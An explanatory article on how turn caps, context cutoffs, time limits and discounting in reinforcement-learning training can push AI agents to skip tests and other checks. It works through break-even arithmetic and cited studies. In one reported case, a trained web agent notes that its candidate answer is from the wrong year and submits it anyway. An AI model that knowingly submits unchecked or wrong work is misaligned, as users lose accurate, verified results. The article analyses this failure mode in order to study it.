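# How step limits, context cutoffs and discounting pressure AI agents to skip checks in training

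## How an agent's attempt ends in training, and why the ending matters

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a command line or a search engine, and reading the results over many turns. A turn is one output of the model, usually containing a tool call, followed by the environment's reply. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the behaviour in the better ones more likely. Developers set a turn cap, the maximum number of turns before the software stops the attempt. A context cutoff ends an attempt when its text fills the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Some training methods add a discount factor, a number of at most 1 that multiplies a reward once for every turn or token of delay. Developers mostly choose the limits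 to save computing power or keep training stable, but caps, cutoffs and discounting can each make a long, careful attempt worth less than a short one.

Suppose a coding agent has 60 turns to repair a bug. Once it has written a fix, it can submit immediately or first spend six turns running tests. Running tests is a check, meaning an action that tests existing work without advancing it. If the fix is right, the tests leave the code unchanged. If the fix is wrong, they may expose the mistake, and the agent will then need more turns to repair it. Submitting also takes a turn, so testing and submitting take at least seven. An agent that finishes its fix on turn 40 has enough turns left to do both, but one that finishes on turn 55 does not. A colleague reviewing the code would probably want the tests run in either case. Whether training encourages the agent to run them depends on how the attempt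 ends and what score it then gets.

### The training loop

The common group-based training methods alternate between two phases, according to *ROSE* (2026), a paper on the computing systems behind agent training. In the first, the model makes several attempts at each task in a batch, all from the same starting state. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory, or rollout. When an attempt ends, a grader gives it a single number. In the second phase, an optimiser uses those numbers to adjust the model's weights, and the adjusted model makes the next batch of attempts.

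The single number is the outcome reward. For the coding agent, it is 1 if the submitted fix passes the grader's tests and 0 if it does not. The grader's tests may differ from the ones the agent can run. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) hide them from the agent throughout in *FrogNano*, a Microsoft Research report on a small coding agent. A check is then only a guide to the grade, since a fix can pass the agent's own tests and still get a reward of 0.

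A raw score of 1 says little by itself, since the task may be one that the model nearly always solves. Group-based methods, of which group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the best known, compare each attempt with its siblings. For a group of G attempts at one task with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of attempt i in its simplest form is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

that is, reward minus group mean. A positive advantage makes the model's outputs in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

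Suppose the coding agent's attempt is one of eight, and three of the other seven succeed. If the agent submits a correct fix, the group mean is 4/8 and its advantage is +0.5. If it has written the same fix but the cap stops it during testing, before it submits, the grader records a 0. The group mean falls to 3/8 and the advantage becomes −0.375, so training discourages the attempt instead of encouraging it, only because of how it ended.

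*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finer-grained rewards for tool-using agents, points out that GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, whether it advances the task or only looks something up. The update therefore reinforces test runs in a successful attempt and discourages them in a failed one, whether or not they affected the result.

The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward, because every advantage is zero. Such groups are common. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) used plain GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software, with eight attempts per task. All the attempts failed in 51% of the groups and all succeeded in 8%, so the model could learn from only the remaining 41%. A cutoff can therefore affect more than the attempt it ends. If that attempt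 was the only one in its group that would have succeeded, scoring it 0 means the model learns nothing from the whole group.

In *T1*, a Tencent report on an agent that works in a Linux terminal, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use one attempt per task. They compare it with the prediction of a second network, the critic, rather than with other attempts at the same task. The attempt's final score still sets the direction of the update.

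### Termination and truncation

Reinforcement learning had terms for how an episode ends before there were language-model agents. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library that gives training environments a common programming interface. The library separates two signals, termination and truncation, that its predecessor had blurred. Termination means the task has reached a state that ends it, such as success or failure. An episode is truncated when a time limit outside the task stops it, even though it could have continued.

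The distinction matters for any algorithm that estimates future reward. The algorithm should set future reward to zero after a termination, because no more can be earned, but should use an estimate after a truncation, because the agent might have earned more. Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a racing game that has a fixed number of laps. If the last lap terminates the episode, a driver on course to crash just past the finish line loses no reward for it. If the last lap only truncates the episode, the driver has an incentive to drive as though the race continued, which makes driving near the end somewhat slower but safer.

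For the coding agent, submitting the fix is a termination and hitting the cap is a truncation. Tang and colleagues likewise count an attempt as truncated if it exceeds either the turn limit or the context limit, and as complete if the agent submits on the last allowed turn. With a cap of 60 turns, an agent that wants to spend six turns on tests must have its fix ready by turn 53 to submit in time. The bug is no different after turn 60, and a user might well allow the agent more time, but a training method that treats turn 60 as the end of the task will favour habits suited to a 60-turn limit.

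Group-based training with an outcome reward needs one score for the whole attempt. When a limit stops the agent before it submits, nobody knows what that score would have been, and the method has no built-in estimate of future reward to use instead. Developers have to supply a rule. Some give the attempt a zero, some grade the unfinished work, and some leave the attempt out of the update.

The way an agent signals that it has finished can decide how most of its attempts end. The 4-billion-parameter model that Kim, Shi and colleagues started from hit the turn limit in about 96% of its attempts under one harness, which required a dedicated finishing action that the model often failed to produce. They built a simpler harness in which any reply without a tool call ends the attempt. With the other settings unchanged, the model's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues,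 rose from 8.3% to 37.2%. The new harness also had simpler tools, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the finishing rule. A much larger model scored 66.5% under both harnesses, but for a weak model at least, much of what looks like inability can be failure to end the attempt properly.

### Explicit and implicit costs

Developers can encourage short attempts by subtracting a penalty for turns or tokens used from the reward. Kim, Shi and colleagues do this from the third of their five training rounds onward, after the model's reasoning had grown longer each round and made training more expensive. A completed, successful attempt earns 1 if the model wrote no more than N tokens. Beyond that it earns 1 − α ln(n/N), where n is the number of tokens written and α sets the strength of the penalty. A successful attempt that uses 2N tokens therefore loses about 0.69α. The penalty doesn't apply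 to failed attempts, so it only affects how successful attempts rank against each other.

Training can also penalize length implicitly, without a term for it in the reward formula. A longer attempt earns less on average, because it is more likely to hit a limit before the agent submits or because discounting shrinks its reward. Ma and colleagues call the effect of discounting a "length tax". With a discount factor below 1, an added turn lowers the credit of the turns before it, whatever the added turn was for.

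A check can add little to a penalty on output length but take up much of the context window. The command that starts a test suite is a few words long, while the printout may run to thousands. The penalty of Kim, Shi and colleagues counts only what the model writes, so the printout doesn't increase it, but the context window has to hold both the command and the printout.

*LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) describes a web-search agent for which the pressure from cutoffs seems to have outweighed an explicit reward for using tools. Each tool call added 0.5% to the score for the answer, up to 15% at 30 calls, provided the answer had some merit. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, tool use rose gradually during training and then settled. With a limit of 64,000 and everything else equal, attempts kept hitting the limit, after which tool use and response length fell sharply. The agent trained with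 the larger limit went on to give a valid answer 99.88% of the time, compared with 66.97% for the other. The second agent's reward also fell to nearly zero, so its run looks more like a collapse of learning under constant cutoffs than a sensible saving of effort. Still, the result shows that training can reduce searching even when the reward formula favours more of it.

Long attempts carry an implicit penalty only where the same work would have earned more reward if it had been shorter or the limit had been higher. A gap in average reward between long and short attempts is not enough to show this. In Tang and colleagues' GRPO run, failed attempts averaged 34,988 tokens and successful ones 24,592, but that difference could arise without any penalty, because hard bugs take longer and the agent fails on them more often, and an agent on the wrong track tends to take extra steps.

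### Why developers set limits, and where they set them

One reason is memory, because a model generating text stores intermediate results for everything in its context. *WAR* (2026), a paper on scheduling such attempts, reports that a request's memory use can start small and grow to tens of gigabytes.

Computing cost is the larger concern in most of these papers. In the simplest set-up, the update cannot begin until every attempt in the batch has finished, so a few slow attempts hold up all the machines. *Heddle* (2026) measured agent training in which the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median one. *TIDE* (2026) found that, in training on database queries and mathematics problems, idle or half-used machines wasted 17–40% of the processor hours in each training step. According to NVIDIA's documentation for the coding part of its Nemotron 3 Super model, *SWE-RL (Stages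 2.1–2.2)*, software tasks have a separate stage because their long attempts would slow down everything trained alongside them.

Some teams cancel the slowest attempts once enough others have finished, a limit that no task description mentions. An agent's deadline then depends on how fast the other attempts are. Yang and colleagues start 560 attempts, keep the first 512 to finish and cancel the rest, and they acknowledge that this creates a mild bias against the longest attempts. *TAILROLL* (2026) likewise stops slow attempts once enough of their group has finished, and leaves the unfinished text out of the training update. On competition mathematics this cut the time spent generating attempts by 18.9–25.0% with no loss of measured reward, though in a single short run. Reward did drop elsewhere, and the paper's tentative explanation is that stopping attempts too eagerly had removed long ones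 that were still useful for training.

Limits also protect the run from agents that get stuck. Nong and colleagues describe search agents that keep rephrasing a hopeless query and cannot tell whether the hypothesis is wrong or the search is badly worded. When an attempt exceeds a set length, their system discards it and restarts from the original question.

The last reason is stability. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that had the same decision rules and differed only in how many actions a solution required. Greater length alone made training severely unstable, and shortening the horizon stabilized it. Tang and colleagues cite this result to support their short training budget. The support is somewhat indirect because the experiment varied how many actions a task needs, while a turn cap limits how many the agent may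 take.

Published limits differ widely:

| Training run | Turns | Context (tokens) | Time or other limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, software repair | 60 (150 at evaluation) | 65,536 (131,072 at evaluation) | – |
| Ma and colleagues, AppWorld (tasks across everyday apps) | 50 | 32,768–36,864 | – |
| Kim, Shi and colleagues, software repair | 75, later 150 | 65,536, later about 131,000 | – |
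| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Super coding stage | 200 | 196,608 | 3,600 seconds |
| Yang and colleagues, terminal tasks | over 300 | – | slowest 48 of 560 attempts cancelled |

A dash means that a limit is left out of this comparison, not that there was none. The caps for software repair alone are 60, 75, 150 and 200 turns, which suggests that the cap depends more on the budget and the model than on how long it takes to fix a bug and test the fix.

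The first row is the most informative because its turn limit is shorter in training than in evaluation. Tang and colleagues explain that the shorter limit restricts the resources needed to collect several attempts per task, whereas in evaluation the agent makes only one attempt and the longer limit leaves it "room to read, verify, and submit". Training attempts under plain GRPO averaged 52 turns against a cap of 60, so six turns of testing would have used most of the average eight-turn margin. The agents also ran fewer tests as training went on, though the study did not establish why.

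These arrangements raise two questions. When does a limit make a check not worth doing for an agent that training pushes toward higher reward? And does the way training treats cut-off attempts affect how thorough the agent becomes?

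## Turn caps and time limits: when a check costs more than it earns

Running tests makes the coding agent's fix more likely to be right, but it also makes it more likely that the cap stops the attempt before the agent submits anything. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how close the agent is to the cap.

### The break-even condition

*Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a study of turn caps, scores an attempt 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it fails or runs out of turns.

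Let H be the turn cap, and let F(n) be the chance that an agent that does no checking submits its work within n turns. Let p be the chance that the work is right if it is submitted. A check takes c turns and raises that chance to p + Δ. Assume for now that slow attempts are as likely to be right as quick ones.

An agent that skips the check needs its work to fit in H turns, so it earns pF(H) on average. An agent that checks needs the same work to fit in H − c turns, because the check uses the rest. The check pays only if

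$$(p+\Delta)\,F(H-c) > p\,F(H)$$

The coding agent has a cap of 60 turns, and a six-turn test run leaves 54 for the rest of the work. Suppose that testing raises the success rate of attempts that finish from 0.60 to 0.72. If 95% of attempts fit in 60 turns and 85% fit in 54, the average reward is 0.72 × 0.85 = 0.612 with testing and 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.570 without it. On harder tasks, where 80% fit in 60 turns and only 62% fit in 54, the average reward is 0.446 with testing and 0.480 without it. Testing still raises the success rate of finished attempts by the same amount, but an agent that learns from reward alone should stop running the tests on these tasks.

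| Case (invented figures) | F(60) | F(54) | Skipping earns | Checking earns | Smallest Δ that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap far away | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.720 | any above 0 |
| Ordinary tasks | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.570 | 0.612 | 0.071 |
| Harder tasks | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.480 | 0.446 | 0.174 |

Rearranging the condition shows where the loss comes from:

$$\Delta\,F(H-c) > p\,\left[F(H)-F(H-c)\right]$$

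The left side is the share of attempts that the check rescues. The right side is the share that were already right but that the check pushes past the cap. Out of 100 attempts at the harder tasks, testing rescues about 7 and pushes about 11 that were already right past the cap.

A check that takes c turns cuts off only the attempts that would otherwise have finished in the last c turns before the cap, regardless of how many finish overall. Suppose the cap is 60 turns and the check takes six. If 80% of attempts finish by turn 54 and the other 20% are stuck in loops that would never end, the check cuts off no attempt that would have finished. If many attempts finish just under the limit, the same check cuts off many of them.

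Repairing a mistake that the check finds also takes turns. If a repair takes r turns, the checking agent's average reward is pF(H − c) + ΔF(H − c − r). If a repair takes four turns and half of the attempts at the harder tasks fit in 50 turns, the average reward for checking falls from 0.446 to 0.432.

An agent that checks only when it has turns to spare does better than either of the others. Ignoring repairs, it earns pF(H) + ΔF(H − c), or 0.554 on the harder tasks, and it never earns less than an agent that always skips. The cap therefore penalizes always checking, but an agent that knows how many turns remain could avoid the loss by checking selectively.

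In group-based training, the 0.034 gap on the harder tasks would be a weak signal. If half the attempts in a group include the check and half skip it, the expected advantage is −0.017 for checking and +0.017 for skipping, while each attempt scores either 0 or 1. It would take roughly 440 attempts of each kind for the gap to equal its standard error. Training runs can collect many thousands of attempts, so the gap could still shift an agent's habits, though slowly and noisily.

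### Real lengths and a real check

Zhang and colleagues report how many turns successful attempts took halfway through training, which gives a rough idea of F from real data. On AppWorld, the shortest success took 9 turns, the median 14, the 90th percentile about 37 and the longest 50, which was the most the benchmark allowed. With a cap of 50, adding a six-turn check would lose only the successes that finished after turn 44, fewer than a tenth of the total. To make up for that loss, the check would at worst have to raise the success rate by about 11% in relative terms, for example from 0.60 to 0.67.

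They also trained agents with a cap of 15 turns. With a six-turn check at the end, the work itself would have to fit in nine turns, the length of the shortest recorded success, so almost none of the recorded successes would fit. This somewhat overstates the loss, since an agent trained with a cap of 15 will learn quicker routes, and the recorded lengths already include any checking the agents did.

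*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested re-checking in agents that use websites. Whenever an untrained agent announced that it had finished, the software prompted it to think again. The agent changed its action about a quarter of the time, and prompting of this kind raised success on 62 test tasks from 23% to at least 28%. By the break-even condition, a re-check with that effect raises expected reward unless it pushes more than about 18% of otherwise finished attempts past the cap. Most of the tasks needed around six steps and the limit was 30, so the re-check was very unlikely to push an attempt past it. With a limit of five or six steps, the same re-check would almost certainly have reduced reward.

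A gain of five percentage points on 62 tasks is about three tasks, so the estimate of the benefit is imprecise. The benefit also varied by website. Success fell on map tasks, perhaps because repeated prompting led the agent to replace correct answers with wrong ones. A check that lowers success has a negative Δ, so it isn't worth doing under any cap.

### When harder work takes longer

Slow attempts are probably less likely to be right than quick ones, although the derivation assumed they were equally likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where agents' errors enter, points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so length is often a sign of error. If the attempts that finish just under the cap are mostly wrong, losing them removes few correct answers.

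On the harder tasks, 62 attempts in 100 finish by turn 54 and another 18 finish between turns 55 and 60. Suppose only 30% of those 18 are right, and the early finishers are right often enough to keep the reward for skipping at 0.480. The check now loses 5.4 successes in 100 instead of 10.8. It still turns 7.4 failures into successes, so the reward for checking is 0.500, higher than for skipping. Checking gives the higher reward as long as fewer than about 41% of the late finishers are right.

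But the benefit of a check may also depend on length. Tests will presumably find more mistakes in a fix that took 55 turns than in one that took 20, but the longer attempt has no turns left to run them. If testing adds only 0.05 to the success rate of early finishers, it saves 3.1 attempts in 100, and skipping tests is again the better policy. A link between length and difficulty can therefore favor either testing or skipping.

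Group-based training removes part of this link because it compares attempts at the same task. It rewards testing on a bug that the agent nearly always fixes in 20 turns and penalizes testing on one that usually takes 57, whatever the average bug is like. If the agent does not distinguish the two kinds of task, its general testing habit will depend on the mix of tasks in training. Tasks that it never solves have no influence.

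### Limits on the clock

Some developers stop an attempt after a fixed time. The break-even condition stays the same, except that H is now the time allowed, F(t) is the chance that the work fits in t minutes, and c is how long the check takes. However, the checks that use the most of the budget can differ. Running a full test suite and rereading a changed file may each take one turn, so they count equally against a turn cap, but the test suite may take twelve minutes and the rereading a few seconds.

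Suppose an agent has 60 minutes for a task and gets a reward of 1 only if it succeeds in time. Without a check, 90% of its attempts finish in time and 60% of those succeed, so its average reward is 0.540. Running the full test suite takes 12 minutes and raises the success rate to 72%, but only 70% of attempts then finish in time, so the average reward falls to 0.504. A one-minute test of the changed function raises the success rate only to 66%, but if 89% of attempts still finish in time, the average reward is 0.587. A time limit can thus train an agent to replace a thorough check with a quick one, and a count of how often it checks would not show the difference.

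When an agent has both a turn cap and a time limit, it may run out of time before it runs out of turns. Under NVIDIA's limits of 200 turns and 3,600 seconds, an agent that uses every turn has an average of 18 seconds for each, including the time the model takes to write. A five-minute test run takes as long as about 17 average turns. Tests can also run more slowly when many attempts share the same hardware.

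*FALCA* (2026) trains research agents in two roles, one that searches for an answer and one that tries to refute it. Each attempt has its own time limit, partly so that "lengthy falsification rounds" do not hold up the rest of the batch. Here, the slow step being limited is the check itself. The method also scores individual turns, so it can reward useful refutations in a way that an outcome reward can't.

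Anything that slows the rest of the work leaves less time for checking. In one training run that Yang and colleagues describe, a faulty setting made 98.3% of the full summaries of earlier work fail. The agents forgot what they had done and repeated it, the average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30, and more attempts reached their time limits. A penalty on length would not have fixed the summaries, and someone who saw only the turn counts could have mistaken the repetition for greater care.

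### Training under different caps

Several teams have trained similar agents under different caps. They mostly report success rates, from which we can learn how a cap affects performance but only a little about checking.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO under fixed caps from 10 to 80 turns. On AppWorld, scored by the best of eight attempts at each task, performance rose from about 17% with a cap of 10 to about 60% with a cap of 30. Caps from 30 to 60 gave much the same result. On BFCL v3, a benchmark of multi-turn function calls, the plateau ran from 20 to 50. They used a discount factor of 1, so discounting played no part. If a higher cap no longer raises success, few attempts are failing because they run out of turns, and a short check should do little to lower the success rate. Where success is still rising steeply with the cap, a few turns used for a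 check could determine whether an attempt succeeds.

A higher turn cap did not always improve success. The same team compared caps of 15 and 50, with three runs each, this time averaging over all eight attempts. On AppWorld, the higher cap raised success from 21.5% to 31.1%. On BFCL, it lowered success from 66.9% to 60.4%, and training became unstable.

Shen and colleagues used a simpler method, keeping only the successful attempts and training the model to imitate them. A cut-off attempt never enters the training data. The break-even condition still applies, because the number of examples a habit contributes depends on how often it leads to success within the cap. With a limit of five steps in training on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the agent improved quickly and then got worse. It often stopped too early in evaluation, although it had up to 30 steps. With a limit of 20, it learned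 slowly and at first treated going back and trying random links as signs of success.

A larger experiment gives the clearest evidence that the cap itself changes how long an agent works. Shen and colleagues trained two agents on the same kind of task, one with a fixed limit of 10 steps and the other with a limit of 30. As training went on, the first agent used fewer and fewer steps, and it went back or started a new web search less often. The second used more steps and drifted into what the team calls aimless exploration. Going back to look at another page uses the same spare turns as testing finished work, though it isn't quite the same kind of check.

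Work on search agents gives further evidence against very short caps. *Beyond Ten Turns* argues that limits of ten turns or fewer keep agents from learning complex strategies. Its system, ASearcher, trains without making the whole batch wait for slow attempts, which removes one of the main reasons for a low cap. A later account, *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, reports that an agent allowed up to 128 actions per attempt analysed its own uncertainty and verified conflicting information, which is close to checking. But the project also built new training questions and started from a strong reasoning model, so this behaviour can't be attributed to the long limit alone.

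In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Kalyan and Andrews limited the number of turns in both training and testing. Their agents, which search legal documents, did better with more turns. *From Player to Master* (2026) trained a model that keeps notes for a game-playing agent, using attempts of either two or five turns. The model trained on five-turn attempts did better over many rounds of play, and its lead grew as evidence accumulated. According to the paper, this is because training on longer attempts teaches the model to revise a hypothesis when new evidence contradicts it. An attempt that ends after two turns leaves little chance for a revision to help.

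### The case for short caps

The strongest argument for a short cap is that long attempts make learning noisy. The same early action can be followed by success in one attempt and failure in another because of what the agent does much later. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) shows that the resulting variance can grow exponentially with the length of the interaction. High variance makes training updates less reliable at favoring useful checks over useless ones.

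In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared turn caps on question-answering tasks that require web search. An agent capped at ten turns did better at first than one capped at five, but its training soon collapsed. The agent capped at five learned steadily and then levelled off. They attribute the collapse to high variance, difficulty assigning credit, and overfitting to accidental behaviours.

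Weak agents also waste the extra turns. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training research agents that handle text and images, found that additional tool calls early in training mostly lengthened attempts that were going to fail. Cutting such attempts short saves computing power and loses few successes. In the break-even condition, this means a check sacrifices little expected reward even though many attempts reach the limit, because the attempts near the cap are mostly wrong.

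More persistence can also make results worse. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on examples of different lengths. On one text-editing task, the agent from the shorter 8K setting succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds of interaction, while the agent from the 16K setting succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23. On another easy task, the 16K agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the script while fixing it. The study varied the length of the examples rather than a cap, and eight attempts is a small sample. Still, the failures show that checking finished work helps only if the agent can tell a real fault from a trivial one.

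### Raising the limit in stages

Developers can start with a low cap, which keeps learning stable, and raise it as the agent improves to leave room for longer strategies. Early in training, when the cap is tight, a check is more likely to make the agent hit the cap before it finishes the task. That risk falls each time the cap rises, unless the agent's attempts lengthen by the same amount.

| Experiment | Low fixed cap | High fixed cap | Staged cap |
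|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, WebVoyager (real websites) | 59.1% (10 steps) | 45.2% (30) | 64.8% (10 to 30) |
| Shen and colleagues, WebArena | 23.8% (10 steps) | 19.0% (30) | 26.1% (10 to 30) |
| Zhang and colleagues, AppWorld | 21.5% (15 turns) | 31.1% (50) | 36.2% (10 to 50), 37.3% (15 to 50) |
| Zhang and colleagues, BFCL v3 | 66.9% (15 turns) | 60.4% (50) | 69.1% (10 to 50), 55.8% (15 to 50) |

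Staging beat both fixed caps in three of the four rows. In the BFCL row, the schedule that rose gradually from 10 turns did well, while the one that jumped from 15 to 20, 30 and 50 did worse than either fixed cap. The second schedule follows the approach of Shen and colleagues, which had worked best on their own websites, so the right pace seems to depend on the task.

Xi and colleagues also raised their caps in stages. A 7-billion-parameter agent went from 34.0% to 38.25% on web-search questions and from 22% to 26% on WebArena. Judging by the scores, the WebArena test probably had 50 tasks, so the gain there would be only about two tasks. Xi and colleagues argue that later, longer stages encourage planning, reflection and backtracking.

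Shen and colleagues measured this last effect. Under the staged cap, the agent's attempts first became shorter, and it backtracked and started new searches less often. All three measures rose again once the limit reached 30 steps. On one cooking question, the agent kept returning to the first recipe it found early in training, but later learned to leave it and compare others. A tight early cap therefore doesn't necessarily remove such habits for good. Checking finished work may be harder to recover, though. When asked to find a software project from 2022, the same trained agent noted that its candidate dated from 2021 and submitted it anyway.

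In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to time limits. Their agent reproduces the results of research papers, a task that can take around 12 hours. They trained it with limits of two, four and then six hours. Its average score on PaperBench, a benchmark of such tasks, rose from 55.9 before reinforcement learning to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 after the three stages. Each stage also added training, so the longer limits may account for only part of the gain.

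In KLong, when time runs out, a second model grades whatever code exists against a detailed list of requirements. An agent that runs slow tests therefore loses only the points it could have earned in the same minutes. If running out of time meant a score of zero, as the break-even condition assumes, slow tests could lose it the whole reward. With a two-hour limit on a twelve-hour task, most attempts ran out of time, so scoring them all as zero would have left almost nothing to learn from.

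Zhang and colleagues set the cap from the agent's own results. Their system takes the 90th percentile of recent successful lengths, adds ten turns, and moves the cap a tenth of the way toward that figure after each update. With the ten added turns, an agent whose work takes as long as the 90th percentile can still fit in a six-turn test run. No success can be longer than the current cap, so a cap based only on past successes tends to shrink. An agent that dropped its checks to save turns would then lower the cap and leave fewer turns for checks later. Without the added turns, the cap sank to 6.8 turns and success on AppWorld was 15.4%, compared with 39.5% with ten. Success didn't rise steadily with the number of added turns, though. It was 12.1% with five and 25.9% with fifteen.

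### Shortening the task instead

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of actions it requires, regardless of which system attempts it. Developers can reduce that number, which affects checking quite differently from reducing the cap.

Kim, Cho and colleagues shortened tasks by letting the agent use actions that each bundle several steps, or by splitting the goal into subgoals. Both methods improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer versions without further training. With a cap of 60 turns, an agent has room for a six-turn check on a 15-turn task but not on a 55-turn task.

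Bundling could also shorten checks. If one command ran the tests and collected the failures, the coding agent's check could take two turns instead of six. With the cap still at 60, that would leave 58 turns for the work. On the harder tasks, if attempts finish at an even rate between turns 54 and 60, 74% of them fit in 58 turns. Checking would then earn 0.533, compared with 0.480 for skipping.

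## Context cutoffs: when reading the results of a check uses up the room to finish

A test run uses one turn whether it prints ten words or ten thousand, but a longer printout leaves less of the context window free. In the simplest set-up, the task instructions, the model's text and all tool output stay in the window until the attempt ends. If the coding agent runs a test suite that prints a long log on turn 10, the log still takes up room on turn 50, when the agent may need it for another edit or for the submission.

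### How a full window leads to a zero

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives an example in which a check fills the context window. A user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a type error. The agent patches the file and runs the tests to verify the patch, and the test output takes the history past the limit. Codex then shortens its history and continues. If it couldn't do this, the attempt would have ended with the patch written but not submitted, and would have scored 0 under a rule that rewards only submitted work.

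A check near the end of the context window is also harder to plan for than one near the turn cap. Running the tests takes one turn, but the agent can't predict how much they will print. One broken import may produce an error message for every test in the suite.

Early in a reinforcement learning run described in *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent sometimes wrote and revised unit tests over and over without submitting. About 20% of attempts, many of which had kept testing, ran out of tokens or turns and earned nothing, although some had already fixed the bug. Average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. Song and colleagues attribute the repeated testing to the model's lack of confidence, and much of it was probably wasted. But the update treats every turn of a failed attempt alike, so it also discouraged any useful testing the agent did before it began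 repeating itself.

### How many checks fit

Suppose the window holds 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which the agent needs 1,536 to submit. A full test log takes 8,000 tokens. A filtered log, which lists only the failures and the totals, takes 400. The number of checks that fit depends on how much of the window the rest of the attempt takes:

| Rest of the attempt (tokens) | Left for checks (tokens) | Full logs that fit | Filtered logs that fit |
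|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 40,000 | 5 | 100 |
| 40,000 | 24,000 | 3 | 60 |
| 52,000 | 12,000 | 1 | 30 |
| 58,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 15 |

These counts ignore the turn cap and the short commands that start the tests. With a cap of 60 turns, an agent that finishes its fix on turn 40 has 19 turns for checks before it must submit. If the rest of its attempt takes 40,000 tokens, it can read three full logs before the window fills, or 19 filtered ones before the turns run out.

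The break-even condition for turn caps also applies to tokens. Suppose 90% of attempts fit in the window without a check, 78% still fit after reading a full log, and 89.5% after reading a filtered one. If 60% of the unchecked attempts that fit are right, reading the full log has to raise that share by about 9.2 percentage points to break even, compared with about 0.3 points for the filtered log.

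An agent can filter test output without weakening the check, because it still runs the same tests and only reads less of the result. But if the filter prints only the names of the failing tests, the agent may need a second command to see the error messages, and if it keeps only the last few lines, it may hide a failure altogether.

### Which checks each limit makes expensive

The next table gives the cost of four checks as a share of a budget of 60 turns, 65,536 tokens and 60 minutes:

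| Check (invented figures) | Share of turns | Share of tokens | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suite, full log (8,000 tokens, 12 minutes) | 1.7% | 12.2% | 20% |
| Full suite, filtered log (400 tokens, 12 minutes) | 1.7% | 0.6% | 20% |
| Ten single tests, one per turn (3,000 tokens, 1 minute) | 16.7% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Rereading a long file (6,000 tokens, 2 seconds) | 1.7% | 9.2% | under 0.1% |

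A turn cap most restricts agents that run many small checks, a context cutoff most restricts checks with long output, and a time limit most restricts slow checks. If training pushes agents toward higher reward, they could learn to batch commands under a turn cap, trim output under a context cutoff, and skip long test suites under a time limit. These are inferences from the arithmetic of these limits, and the few relevant measurements are mixed.

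In the one case where a team counted, the evidence goes against the prediction about batching. Kim, Shi and colleagues built a harness that accepts several tool calls in one turn, but their small coding agent used this less as training went on, and the final version did so only 1.71% of the time. When the team trained the habit back in, the rate rose to 17.7% and the average attempt shrank from 53.5 steps to 36.6, while the solve rate fell slightly, from 61.5% to 59.6%. Batching would therefore have saved many turns, but training under a cap did not preserve it. The cap may have been too high to matter. The count also misses commands chained together inside a single shell call.

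The same agent did learn to stay within its limits more often. Kim, Shi and colleagues tested it in a harness not used in training, with limits of 131,000 tokens and 150 turns. It never overflowed the context window, while the untrained model did so 26 times. The trained agent also hit the turn cap in 9.8% of attempts, compared with 31.6% for the untrained model. The improvement could have come from shorter output, fewer checks or better fixes, which the report doesn't separate.

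Developers can also trim output by giving the agent better tools. Song and colleagues added a tool that looks up where a piece of code is defined and used, replacing long text searches. After further training with it, their agent read 23.7% fewer tokens and took 17.5% fewer turns, with almost the same solve rate (61.0%, compared with 61.4%). They caution that the extra training accounts for some of the saving.

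### Clearing old output and summarizing the history

A more direct remedy is to delete old tool output. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a feature that clears stale tool results, including old test results, as an agent approaches its context limit. An 8,000-token log then no longer takes up room for the rest of the attempt. In a 100-turn web-search evaluation, the feature let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed for lack of context, and cut token use by 84%.

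Song and colleagues argue that this suits web search but harms coding, because the agent has to reread files or guess what they contained. The evidence for such harm is weak. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output, enough for five full logs, and replaces older output with a placeholder. Combined with summaries, it did about as well as summaries alone when agents had to reproduce three research papers in code. The paper also cites an earlier comparison on SWE-bench Verified, in which agents solved as many issues with old output hidden as with summaries, at lower cost.

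*SWE-AGILE* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead shortens the model's own reasoning. At each step, the agent writes about 820 tokens of reasoning and a digest of about 27 tokens. After a few steps, the digest replaces the reasoning in the context window. Over 25 steps, this frees nearly 20,000 tokens, enough for two full test logs. Tool output stays in full, so a long log takes up as much room as before.

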